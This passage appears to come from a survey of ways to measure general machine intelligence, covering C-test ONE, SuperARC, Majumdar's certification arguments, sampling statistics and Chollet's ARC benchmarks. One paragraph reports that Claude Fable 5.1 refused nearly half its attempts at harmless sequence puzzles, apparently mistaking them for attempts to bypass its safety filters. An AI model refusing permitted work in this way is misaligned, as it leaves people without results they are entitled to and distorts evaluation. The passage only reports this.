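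The cost of a prompt comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to text. At each point, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A token with probability P costs −log₂ P bits, so a token with a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit and one with a probability of 1/1,024 costs 10. The cost of a prompt p that follows a text x is the sum over its tokens:

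c(p | x) = −Σ log₂ P(pᵢ | x, p₁ … pᵢ₋₁)

A common phrase takes fewer bits to encode than a surprising one. Counting tokens would miss this difference, because with a vocabulary of about 100,000, every token would take around 17 bits, however predictable it was.

The difficulty of a series is a version of Kt. It is the size of the smallest prompt that gets the reference model to continue the series correctly, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens the model uses to do so. Because the prompt comes after the visible terms, it only has to supply what the model cannot infer from them. If the model needs no prompt, the first part of the sum is zero.

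One item interleaves Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week, and begins "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday". The visible terms include only four tastes, and the next term is "umami", the fifth. The main reference model, Qwen3-14B, is an open model small enough for a modest graphics card. Without a prompt, it restarted the list of tastes and answered "sweet". The prompt "basic tastes", at 30.8 bits, did not help. The prompt "5 basic tastes", at 31.6 bits, produced the correct answer after 1,184 tokens of reasoning and answer. Adding the base-2 logarithm of 1,184, which is 10.2, to the prompt's 31.6 bits gives the item a difficulty of 41.8 bits.

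An item has to pass three checks before it receives a difficulty:

1. **Validity.** A mid-sized model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, writes a rule and the series it produces. The same model, in fresh sessions where it sees only the rule, has to reproduce the series consistently.
2. **Unquestionability.** Gemini also writes rival rules that fit the visible terms and then diverge. The item is blocked if any rival costs no more than the cheapest full rule plus a margin, which is the cost of adding an exception such as "except the sixth term". For the Michelin item the limit was 152.1 bits. With five visible terms, a rule that repeats those five costs only 138.9 bits. With 13 terms the cheapest rival costs 165.0, so the test shows 13.
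3. **Certification.** The reference model has to produce up to 20 further terms from the visible ones and some description of the rule. This shows that a weak model can carry out the solution, even if it could never have found it.

Gemini produced 151 items, of which 107 were valid. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, 71 of those were unquestionable and 51 received certification.

The third check is the main advance on the 1998 test, because it lets a weak examiner set problems for a stronger test-taker. But the difficulties reported in C-test ONE are only upper limits. There are about 10²⁵ five-token prompts alone, so the procedure tries only a few promising ones. In an item based on the reversed names of months, the prompt "Month names reversed" succeeded at 39.5 bits, but "Months reversed", which takes slightly fewer bits, was never tried. Kt is computable in principle, but any practical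 search for the shortest program can give only an upper limit.

### What the twelve models scored

Hernández-Orallo gave the test to GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5 nano, four Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1), four Gemini models (3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.6 Flash and 3.8 Flash) and two small open models, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each model had three attempts at every item and had to give the next five terms without a mistake. On the 71 unquestionable items, average scores ranged from 8.5% for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 59.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

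Accuracy on the 51 certified items falls steadily as the difficulty rises:

| Difficulty in bits | Items | All twelve models | Six strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The rank correlation between difficulty and accuracy is −0.79 (95% interval −0.87 to −0.67), where −1 would mean that every harder item had a lower success rate. This is good evidence that the procedure can predict which items models will fail without using their results.

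This result is weaker evidence for Levin's formula in particular. Without the time term, the correlation is −0.78. Time enters through a logarithm, so even a million tokens would add only 20 bits. Simply counting the characters in the rule as Gemini first wrote it gives a correlation of −0.68. On the harder half of the items, the more elaborate measure correlates more strongly with the accuracy of the six strongest models, at −0.48 against −0.31 for the character count.

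A model's ability, in bits, is the difficulty at which its fitted success rate is 50%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash this is 143 bits. Ten of the twelve models also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.76. This correlation is imprecise because it is based on only ten models. Newer and larger models also tend to do better on most tests, so many other hard tests might correlate with the index as well.

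Refusals complicate the results for the Claude models. Fable 5.1 declined 100 of its 213 attempts, possibly because some series look like efforts to bypass its safety filters. Hernández-Orallo therefore used a setting that passes refused requests to another model, which supplied about two fifths of the replies under Fable's name. Leaving out the attempts that still had no answer leaves the correlation at −0.79, but Fable's score is uncertain.

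Hernández-Orallo claims that there is a "supra-intelligence window", a range of items that are too hard for a model but that the examiner can still certify. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve models, the window runs from 190 bits, where the model's fitted success rate drops below one third, to 380 bits, the difficulty of the hardest certified item.

Only ten items lie in this window, and only one of them is above 303 bits. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of the ten on most of its attempts. With so few items, its true success rate could be from 3% to 56%, so it might not be below one third. Two of the ten are also probably easier than their ratings, because Qwen3-14B needed a prompt that spelled out lists that stronger models have already learned. Still, none of the six strongest models solved more than three of the ten on most attempts. The width of the window is uncertain, but a 14-billion-parameter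 model can certify problems that much stronger models mostly fail.

### SuperARC

Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC*, also test pattern-finding with series, but they try to remove human knowledge. They gave language models 100 short binary sequences and asked for a formula that reproduces each one. The score is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

where ρ₁ is the share of sequences for which the model finds a genuine formula, ρ₂ the share for which it only lists the positions of the ones, and ρ₃ the share for which it only prints the sequence. Each δ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the formulas are simpler relative to the sequences. A model that copies everything can score at most 0.01.

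The test estimates a sequence's complexity by splitting it into short blocks and looking each one up in a table of how often very small programs produce it. It then combines the values and adjusts for repeated blocks. This is computable because the table already exists, but it can miss patterns that extend across blocks, and changing the block size can change which of two sequences counts as more complex.

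GPT-4.5 scored highest among the language models, at 0.042. It listed the positions of the ones every time. Several newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored zero because all their answers were wrong. The table-based method scores 1.000, which Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues say is by design. They conclude that language models are far from general intelligence and that newer versions often regress.

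The scores do not support such a broad conclusion. Models that copied all 100 sequences scored 0.007 or 0.008, so they ranked above models that got every formula wrong. Copying can also be the right answer. Fewer than one in 500 binary strings of a given length have a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string itself, so most strings cannot be shortened much. The table-based method's perfect score is not independent evidence of its ability, because the scoring uses the same method as its standard.

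Hernández-Orallo, who has a rival test, objects that SuperARC uses a fixed set of sequences and does not exclude alternative continuations. He also finds it unsurprising that models asked to explain binary strings mostly answer with the equivalent of "print the sequence". The two sides disagree about the role of knowledge. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues found that models did much better when sequences of ordinary whole numbers were included, but they attributed the improvement to memorised formulas and treated it as a bias. C-test ONE counts such knowledge as part of intelligence, on the grounds that people also solve new problems by combining what they know.

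### Whether a language model settles the choice of machine

Hernández-Orallo argues that using a language model as the reference machine makes the choice of machine meaningful, because what counts as simple for the model reflects human language and culture. He supports this by repeating the analysis with two other models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning. The three machines produce almost identical rankings of the twelve test-takers, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. This is reassuring, but agreement is easier when the test-takers range from a tiny model to some of the strongest available.

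C-test ONE is also less sensitive to differences between machines, which undermined universal intelligence. A 7-bit difference changes an environment's weight by a factor of 128 in universal intelligence, but only moves an item 7 bits along the difficulty scale in C-test ONE.

The disagreements are often much larger than that. The item based on reversed months has a difficulty of 50 bits under Qwen3-14B, 114 under Qwen3-8B and 128 under Phi-4-reasoning, because Qwen3-14B needed only three words and the other two machines needed the whole rule. The correlation between difficulty and accuracy falls to −0.53 with Qwen3-8B and −0.72 with Phi-4-reasoning. The supra-intelligence window for GPT-5.6 Sol shrinks to between 178 and 187 bits under Phi-4-reasoning and disappears under Qwen3-8B, which certifies nothing hard enough to produce one. All ten items above 190 bits depend on Qwen3-14B alone.

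The difficulty ratings also favour the machine that produced them. Hernández-Orallo had Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning take the 28 items that both could certify, and each machine's own ratings predicted its failures better than the other machine's ratings did. For the twelve other models, the two sets of ratings predicted failures about equally well. He therefore excludes reference machines from the ranking.

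Using a language model as the reference machine still requires someone to choose the model, and with it the training data, the tokens and a mainly English-language and Western culture. The definition allows a developer to train a reference model to assign the highest probability to a favoured rule, which would be equivalent to Hibbard's chess machine. The practical safeguard is that the reference models are public and fixed, so others can repeat the calculation with a different one.

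### Whether series can stand for general intelligence

The argument for using series is that they test prediction, which is useful for almost every goal. A system that could find the shortest program behind any data would also be very good at predicting what comes next. AIXI combines ideal prediction of this kind with planning. Human intelligence tests have also long used series.

But predicting well is not the same as acting well. A system that continues a series is given the evidence, while an agent in an unfamiliar environment has to decide what to try and may lose something by trying. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues concede that a system could excel at SuperARC while lacking social intelligence, common sense or goal-directed behaviour. Their own table-based method is close to an example, since it gets full marks but was built only to find patterns. Similarly, the exhaustive search that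 sets the difficulty of the original C-test could answer the test's questions but can do nothing else.

C-test ONE is harder to pass with a special-purpose program, because its items draw on subjects from cookery to navigation. But many of its hardest items are difficult because they combine many arbitrary operations. One series names the snooker balls in order with a number after each. To get each number, the solver multiplies the term's position by the ball's value, squares the result, adds up its digits, adds the position, reverses the digits and halves the answer if it is even. The fourth term is "brown 71". The series has a difficulty of 303 bits, and none of the twelve models solved it in 36 attempts. Failing it shows a limit on pattern-finding, but it is unclear how much that limit matters outside the test.

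A short rule can also be practically impossible to discover. For example, a series could consist of the first byte of a cryptographic hash of each whole number. A cryptographic hash scrambles its input and is designed so that nobody can work backwards from the output. The rule fits in one line and runs quickly, so its Kt could be low, but the terms would look random. C-test ONE avoids such items only because its reference models cannot calculate a hash.

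Hernández-Orallo presents series as a first step and suggests small games as a possible next one. A game's difficulty would depend on the complexity of a successful solution, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula uses the complexity of the game's own program. A complicated game with a simple winning strategy would count as easy. Such a test would restore the exploration missing from the 1998 C-test, but the examiner would have to search for the simplest winning strategy instead of the simplest continuation of a series.

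## Whether any procedure can certify that a system is general

The tests described so far can rank systems, but declaring a system an AGI also requires a standard and a way to check that the system meets it. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "this system is an AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use. Majumdar also argues that even then, no program can determine in every case whether the statement is true. The first claim is sound, but the arguments for the second have gaps.

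### AGI relative to a task distribution

Majumdar writes the statement as

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

where A is the agent, T is a family of tasks, μ (mu) is the task distribution, Π (pi) is the performance measure, and B is a budget that limits computation, memory, practice, time and tool use.

The agent has to meet nine conditions. Most of the arguments need only one of them, breadth, which requires that

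P(Π ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

for a task drawn at random from μ. Here θ (theta) is the pass mark and δ (delta) is the share of tasks that the agent may fail. If θ is 0.8 and δ is 0.05, the agent must score at least 0.8 on at least 95% of tasks. The other eight conditions cover learning new tasks, benefiting from earlier ones, combining skills, coping with altered tasks, pursuing goals, using tools, judging its own chances of success and respecting constraints.

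The definition sets no minimum on the variety of tasks. It allows a distribution that always picks the same arithmetic problem, and a pocket calculator would meet the breadth condition under that distribution. Majumdar's proof that an agent can be an AGI under one distribution and not under another uses two distributions that each contain a single task. The definition therefore lists what a claim of AGI has to specify, but someone still has to decide which distributions are varied enough to count as "general".

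One way to avoid choosing a distribution over tasks is to require good performance under all of them. Majumdar shows that for a finite set of tasks, an agent's average score under the least favourable distribution equals its score on its worst task. An agent that passes every task in the set therefore passes under every distribution over it, so a distribution-independent standard does exist, although Majumdar concludes that none does. The standard is very strict, since adding one impossible task makes every agent fail.

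### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

Majumdar also appeals to the no-free-lunch theorems, which the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert began publishing in the 1990s. Suppose a learner sees yes-or-no labels for three objects and has to predict the label of a fourth. If all 16 ways of labelling the four objects are equally likely, the fourth label is "yes" half the time, whatever the first three were. Every learner is therefore right half the time on average, and any learner that does better on some labellings does worse on others. Majumdar infers that nobody can define general learning without assuming something about which tasks come up.

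The usual reply is that real tasks are nothing like a uniform draw from all possible tasks. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption that random and structured data are equally likely "misguided", because the world is full of structure that a learner can exploit. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested this idea by rearranging tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and giving them to neural networks designed for computer vision. The networks found patterns in the labels, although the tables had no visual structure. Even language models with random weights were more likely to produce simple continuations of a sequence than complex ones. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that real data from very different fields share a bias towards simplicity, so one learner can do well in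 many of them.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, uses the uniform distribution over problems as a mathematical tool for comparing algorithms, without claiming that all problems are equally likely. An algorithm's actual performance depends on how well it matches the problems it meets. Wolpert adds that the non-uniformity of real problems doesn't establish that match, because their distribution could favour a different algorithm. Someone has to show that the match exists, and Goldblum and colleagues' experiments are evidence of it for the data they tried.

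The two sides therefore disagree less than it seems. The theorems support Majumdar's view that generality is relative to a distribution, but they give no reason to think that a single system can't be very good at nearly everything people want done.

### Cliff sets and small changes in the tasks

Majumdar next argues that even a correct certificate would be fragile. Almost every agent fails some tasks, and Majumdar calls a group of failed tasks a cliff set if arbitrarily small changes in the task distribution can reach it.

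Majumdar measures change by total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any group of tasks under two distributions. If coding rises from 20% to 23% of all tasks and writing falls from 80% to 77%, with the mix within each unchanged, the distance is 0.03. Majumdar invalidates a certificate by replacing a share η (eta) of the original distribution with a task that the agent fails. The new distribution is at most η away from the original, and the agent fails at least a share η of the tasks in it. If η is greater than δ, the agent no longer meets the breadth condition.

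Majumdar concludes that "arbitrarily small" shifts can destroy the AGI property, but the proof only works for shifts larger than δ, the share of tasks the agent may fail. If δ is 5%, the shift must be more than 5 percentage points. Smaller shifts can break the certificate only if the agent's failure rate was already close to δ.

In general, a shift of size ε changes the average of any score between 0 and 1 by at most ε. Such an average can be written as the sum, over all levels t from 0 to 1, of the probability of scoring above t:

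average = ∫₀¹ P(Π > t) dt

The shift changes each of these probabilities by at most ε, and the levels cover a range of length 1, so the total changes by at most ε. The same bound holds for a pass rate, because it is the average of a score that is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A system that passes 99% of tasks and needs 95% therefore keeps its certificate under any shift of up to 4 percentage points, while one that passes exactly 95% can lose it under a tiny shift.

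Majumdar's theorem on robustness has a similar flaw. According to the theorem, an agent isn't robust if some alteration noticeably lowers its score on any share of tasks above zero. But the definition of robustness allows a certain share of such tasks, and the proof is valid only if that share is zero. If an alteration harms 2% of tasks and the definition allows 5%, the agent is still robust.

Cliff sets are a more serious problem under other measures of distance. The Wasserstein distance uses a measure of how far apart two tasks are, and depends on how much probability has to move and how far. Suppose an examiner rewords every question in an exam, so that each new question is 0.01 away from the old one. The Wasserstein distance between the exams is at most 0.01, but their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, because they have no question in common. A system that had memorised the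 original wording could fall from 100% to 0%, and no margin would protect it. It would be safe only if its scores changed gradually between similar tasks. If the score changes by at most L times the distance between two tasks, the average changes by at most L times the Wasserstein distance.

Whether a system has cliffs of this kind is an empirical question, and an examiner can investigate it by rewording the tasks.

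### Rice's theorem

Majumdar's strongest claim rests on a theorem that H. G. Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to any property that depends on what a program does rather than how it is written, and that some programs have and others lack. Rice proved that no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

Suppose a certifier could tell from any agent's code whether it is general. For any program P, we can write an agent Q that first runs P to the end, ignores the result, and then behaves exactly like a known AGI. Q is general if P finishes, but never does anything if P runs forever. The certifier could therefore be used to determine whether P finishes. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for all programs, so no such certifier can exist.

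Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, stresses that Rice's theorem is about procedures that work for every program, so it doesn't prevent anyone from proving something about one particular program. Fox also doubts that the theorem applies to intelligence at all, because it covers only properties that depend on a program's answers and not on its speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would probably have thought it less intelligent, even if the answers were the same. Fox therefore disputes the argument by Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), who used the theorem to conclude that no procedure can recognise intelligent machines. Fox considers the question still open.

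The same difficulty affects Majumdar's proof, which considers only agents that stay within the budget B. Rice's proof needs the agent Q, and Q exceeds the budget if P runs for too long. An examiner can run Q until its time is up and count an unfinished task as a failure. Majumdar applies Rice's theorem to budget-limited agents without showing that it holds for them.

If the set of tasks is also finite, the theorem no longer rules out certification. An agent limited to a billion steps can read only so much input and use only so many random bits, so a trial can go in only finitely many ways. Provided the tasks also finish, an examiner can run every possible trial, add up the probabilities of those the agent passes, and compare the total with 95%. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about neural networks that run for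 a fixed number of steps. If the input has L bits, checking all 2^L inputs answers any question about the outputs that a program can decide.

This check usually takes too much computation to be practical. A question of 125 characters is about 1,000 bits long, and there are about 10³⁰¹ possible inputs of that length. Faster methods exist for some networks, but the general problem is hard. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) considers networks with only four units per layer. If such a network can feed its output back into itself without limit, it can imitate any computer. If it runs only once, a procedure can check whether any input in a given range leads to an output in a given range, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reviews several results of this kind and notes that they describe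 the worst case, so some systems and properties may be much easier to check.

If there are infinitely many tasks and the budget can grow from task to task, part of the original problem returns. *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (Matos, 2016) studies programs in which the number of times each loop repeats is fixed before the loop starts, so every program finishes. Rice's theorem is false for these programs, because some properties, such as what a program prints for the input 0, can be found by running it. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (Hoyrup, 2015) works out exactly which properties a procedure can still decide, including any property that depends only on the program's outputs for a fixed, finite list of inputs.

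But no procedure can decide for every such program whether it ever prints 0. For any program P, we can build an agent that runs P for t steps on task number t, fails the task if P finishes at exactly step t, and passes otherwise. This agent always answers, and it fails some task exactly when P eventually finishes. Certifying that it never fails would again require solving Turing's problem.

Majumdar's breadth condition is easier to check, because it tolerates some failures. Suppose task number t comes up with probability 2^(−t). The first ten tasks then account for more than 99.9% of the distribution, and running them gives the pass rate to within 0.1 percentage points. Running more tasks narrows the range, so the examiner can eventually reach a verdict on any agent whose pass rate isn't exactly at the threshold. A procedure that gives the right verdict on every agent may still be impossible,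 but only because of agents exactly at the threshold.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no procedure can check a property across all possible finite configurations, but accepts that exhaustive search can check one fixed, finite system. An examiner who certifies one system on one set of tasks doesn't need such a general procedure. The result matters more for a system that rewrites itself, since a certificate covers only the version the examiner tested.

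### How much evidence a run of passed tasks provides

Testing a random sample of tasks takes much less work than checking all of them and doesn't require access to the system's code, but the examiner can no longer be certain that the system is general.

Majumdar argues that no finite set of results can settle whether a system is an AGI under every possible distribution. The proof compares a distribution on which the system passes every task with one that includes a failed task with probability ε > δ. If none of the n sampled tasks is the failed one, the examiner can't tell the two distributions apart. Majumdar concludes that any decision rule must be wrong at least half the time in the worst case.

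But the chance of missing the failed task is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows. If ε is 5.1%, that chance is below 5% after 59 tasks. The proof therefore doesn't support its conclusion for these two distributions. A sample is of little use only when the distributions are nearly identical, for instance when the system passes 95% of tasks under one and 94.999% under the other.

The same formula gives the number of tasks an examiner needs. If a system's true pass rate is p, it passes n random tasks in a row with probability pⁿ. To support a pass rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence, the examiner needs a run so long that a system with a lower rate would complete it at most 5% of the time:

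0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The examiner therefore needs 59 tasks without a failure. The requirement grows roughly in inverse proportion to the failure rate:

| Pass rate to support | Tasks passed without a failure | Chance that a system exactly at this rate passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 4.8% |
| 99% | 299 | 5.0% |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 5.0% |

The 95% describes how the method performs over many uses, not the chance that this particular system is good enough. The plan can also allow failures if the examiner decides this in advance. With one failure allowed, it takes 93 tasks to support a pass rate of 95%.

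The calculation assumes that the examiner draws the tasks independently and at random from the distribution the claim is about. If someone picks 299 tasks by hand, the formula doesn't apply. If the 299 tasks are variations on one problem, they may provide little more evidence than a single task. The system also has to stay the same throughout, and the grading has to be correct.

Retries invalidate the result too. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a system, each with a true pass rate of exactly 95%, and gives each version its own sample of 59 tasks. The chance that at least one version passes all its tasks is about 63%, so reporting only that version provides very little evidence that its true pass rate is above 95%.

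Rare tasks can also go untested. If one kind of task makes up 0.1% of the distribution, a sample of 299 tasks has a 74% chance of containing none. A system that fails every such task but passes all the others will usually be certified as passing at least 99% of tasks. The certificate would be correct, but it would be of little use if the rare tasks were the most important ones.

Passing a series of tasks also covers only one of Majumdar's nine conditions. To test another, whether the system benefits from earlier tasks, the examiner has to compare it with a copy that never saw them.

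### The argument that machines cannot reach AGI

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is mathematically impossible, which would mean that no machine could ever be correctly certified as general. In their view, human intelligence comes from the human body in its natural and social surroundings, a complex system that mathematics can describe only partially. They argue that computers can only carry out mathematical models, so without an adequate model, no amount of computing power will reproduce the system's behaviour.

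The formal part of Landgrebe and Smith's argument is about ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history matches the average over all possible histories. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original amount, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is also non-ergodic, so the situations a machine meets will always differ from its training data, and good results in training don't guarantee good performance later.

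Landgrebe and Smith consider two theoretical objections. The first is that neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. They reply that this doesn't show that training will find the right function, or that a stable function exists. The second is that the brain is a physical system, so a sufficiently powerful computer could simulate it. They reply that nobody could obtain the necessary equations or measure the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles.

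These replies show that the objections prove neither that AGI is possible nor that it is impossible. An AGI doesn't have to simulate a brain, just as an aeroplane doesn't have to simulate a bird. The absence of a guarantee doesn't mean that a system will fail. Landgrebe and Smith say that human brains respond well to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they hold that the brain is entirely material, so by their account at least one kind of physical system can do this. Their argument needs a reason why no trained machine could, and the lack of a complete mathematical model of the brain isn't one.

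Landgrebe and Smith also cite audits that found flawed questions and contamination in well-known benchmarks, but they concede that such failures do not prove their thesis. If a coding benchmark overstated a model's ability, the benchmark can't establish that ability, though the model may still have it. They also acknowledge that models still perform measurably, though less well, on tests designed to resist contamination.

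They do make a testable prediction, that machines will fail on constantly renewed tasks with material absent from their training. GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, with the standard harness, is evidence against a strong version of this prediction. A weaker version, that performance drops when tasks change, is much more plausible and applies to any certificate based on a sample. If the tasks people give a system change by more than its margin, the examiner has to draw a new sample and retest the system.

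## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new tasks

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposes measuring how much skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. The measures described so far instead score how well a system performs. Chollet argues that performance is a poor guide to intelligence because developers can improve it by building knowledge of a task into a system or training it on a huge number of examples, and neither necessarily makes the system better at handling anything new.

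### How developers can buy skill

In the 1960s, T. G. Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests, using a method he had worked out himself. In Chollet's view, the intelligence in such cases is the programmer's, and the program is no more intelligent than the paper a proof is written on.

Training data can have the same effect. For example, a lookup table could store situations from a video game, each with a good move, and handle a new situation by copying the move from the most similar stored one. With enough data it could play very well, even though it generalises only through a fixed similarity rule, which more data does not improve.

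Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, a system that beat top human players at the game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It could play with only 16 of the game's 100-plus characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines intelligence as the rate at which a learner "turns its experience and priors into new skills". His formula separates the learner from the "skill program" it produces. During training, the learner sees situations from a task, responds and gets feedback. It then produces a final skill program, which is run on new situations without further help. The program's average score is its skill at the task.

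The learner's intelligence is

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

with these terms:

- θ (theta) is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω (omega) is the value of solving it. The examiner chooses both.
- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers only the curricula after which the learner solves the task, so a learner that succeeds half the time gets about half the credit.
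- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the learner had before training.
- E stands for experience, the share of the solution that the training data made available.
- GD is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that is still missing after combining the original learner with the simplest program that handles the training situations perfectly.

Chollet measures these shares with Kolmogorov complexity, which he writes as H. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task, and let H(S | x) be the length of the shortest program that produces S when it receives x as input. Then

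P = [H(S) − H(S | original learner)] / H(S)

E = Σ [H(S | learner) − H(S | learner, new data)] / H(S), summed over the steps of training

GD = H(S | original learner, simplest training solution) / H(S)

A task has high generalisation difficulty when the shortest program that fits the training data needs a lot of extra information before it can pass the test. Suppose the task is to label numbers as true or false, and the training data are −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). One of the shortest programs that fit both is "true if above zero", but it gets the next number wrong if that number is −0.1 and its label is true. A longer program that stores both training numbers and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

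In an invented example, three learners all end up solving a task equally well. The shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, ω and θ are both 1, and the learners always succeed.

| Learner | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Slow | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Mostly preprogrammed | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

The quick learner starts with 200 bits of the solution and gets 200 more from the data. The slow learner must see the same data twice, so its experience counts double. The preprogrammed learner starts with 600 bits, which increases the denominator and leaves less to generalise.

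By design, a system that can already do a task perfectly therefore gets almost no credit for it. But many people would call a system with a vast store of usable knowledge intelligent, and C-test ONE counts such knowledge in a model's favour. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. Chollet offers his definition as a useful target for research and doesn't claim that it is the only true one.

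### Why nobody can calculate it

Every share in the formula depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable. To score a learner on a task, an examiner would need to know the shortest possible solution and how much of it the learner contained at the start. For a language model, finding out how much it contained means analysing billions of trained parameters. The examiner would then have to repeat the calculation for every course of training that could lead to success.

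The choice of reference machine matters less here than in universal intelligence because complexity appears only in ratios. If changing the machine shifts each complexity by up to 7 bits, P changes by less than 2 percentage points for a 1,000-bit solution, but the result could change completely for a 20-bit solution.

The examiner also has to choose the tasks and assign each a value. Chollet accepts this and proposes using tasks that matter to people, arguing that intelligence always has a scope.

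### How the ARC benchmarks stand in for the formula

If two learners have the same priors and the same experience, the one that ends up with more skill is the more intelligent. An examiner can therefore avoid calculating priors and experience by keeping them about equal for everyone. The ARC (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) benchmarks are meant to do this by making each task new to both the system and its developers.

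To control priors, the tasks should require only Core Knowledge, a set of assumptions that some developmental psychologists think people are born with. It includes the ideas that objects persist and move as wholes, that some things pursue goals, that small quantities can be compared and added, and that shapes can be symmetrical or lie inside one another.

ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published in 2019, contains 1,000 puzzles, 200 of them private. Each gives about three examples of a coloured grid before and after some transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. Giving so few examples limits the solver's experience with each puzzle.

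Chollet listed several weaknesses himself. Nobody had measured the puzzles' generalisation difficulty or shown that scores predicted anything outside the test. Each puzzle also usually has only one test grid, which is weak evidence that a solver has acquired a skill. *PotARCin* (2026) addresses this by testing whether a solver can apply the rule it inferred to closely related cases.

ARC-AGI-2 kept the format in March 2025 but requires more steps of reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports that people take about 300 seconds on an average puzzle, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. The foundation runs annual contests in which systems work offline with limited computing power. The best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from about 20% in 2020 to 53.5% in 2024. The contest report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), records that the 2025 winner scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2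 at $0.20 per task.

Chollet suggested a more direct test in 2019. The solver would request new examples of a task until it could do the task reliably, and its score would depend on how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to this design.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. The player has to find out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it.

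*ARC-AGI-3* excludes letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go" from its games. The games' full names are kept private in case they give away the goal. Each game has at least six levels and more than one mechanic. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

Every game must also differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. To compare two games, the designers write a separate program to solve each one, then look for a single program that solves both. If the joint program is at least 50% shorter than the two separate programs combined, the games are probably too similar.

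This is a practical substitute for comparing Kolmogorov complexities, but it is lenient. Suppose each separate program has 400 lines and neither can be shortened. The games fail only if the joint program has 400 lines or fewer, so that the second game requires no extra code. If the second game shares three quarters of its solution with the first, the joint program has about 500 lines and the pair passes.

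Automated checks look for levels that a player could win by luck. In one check, a program makes up to a million random moves and must not complete any level after the introduction. In another, a program maps the states a level can reach and estimates how often random play would win, with a limit of 1 in 10,000. The designers tolerate some luck on first levels. For example, random play wins the first level of the public game ls20 once in 355 attempts.

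Twenty-five of the games are public and intentionally easier. The other 110 are private and use a wider range of mechanics. Half of the private games are for testing commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, and the other half are for the contest.

The designers recruited members of the public in San Francisco and had ten people attempt each game once, without instructions. Some of the public games had more players, and one had 54. A game was eligible only if at least two people completed every level.

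A typical person can't necessarily solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, although ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people completed the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Only 2 of 12 players finished the game sp80.

### Relative Human Action Efficiency

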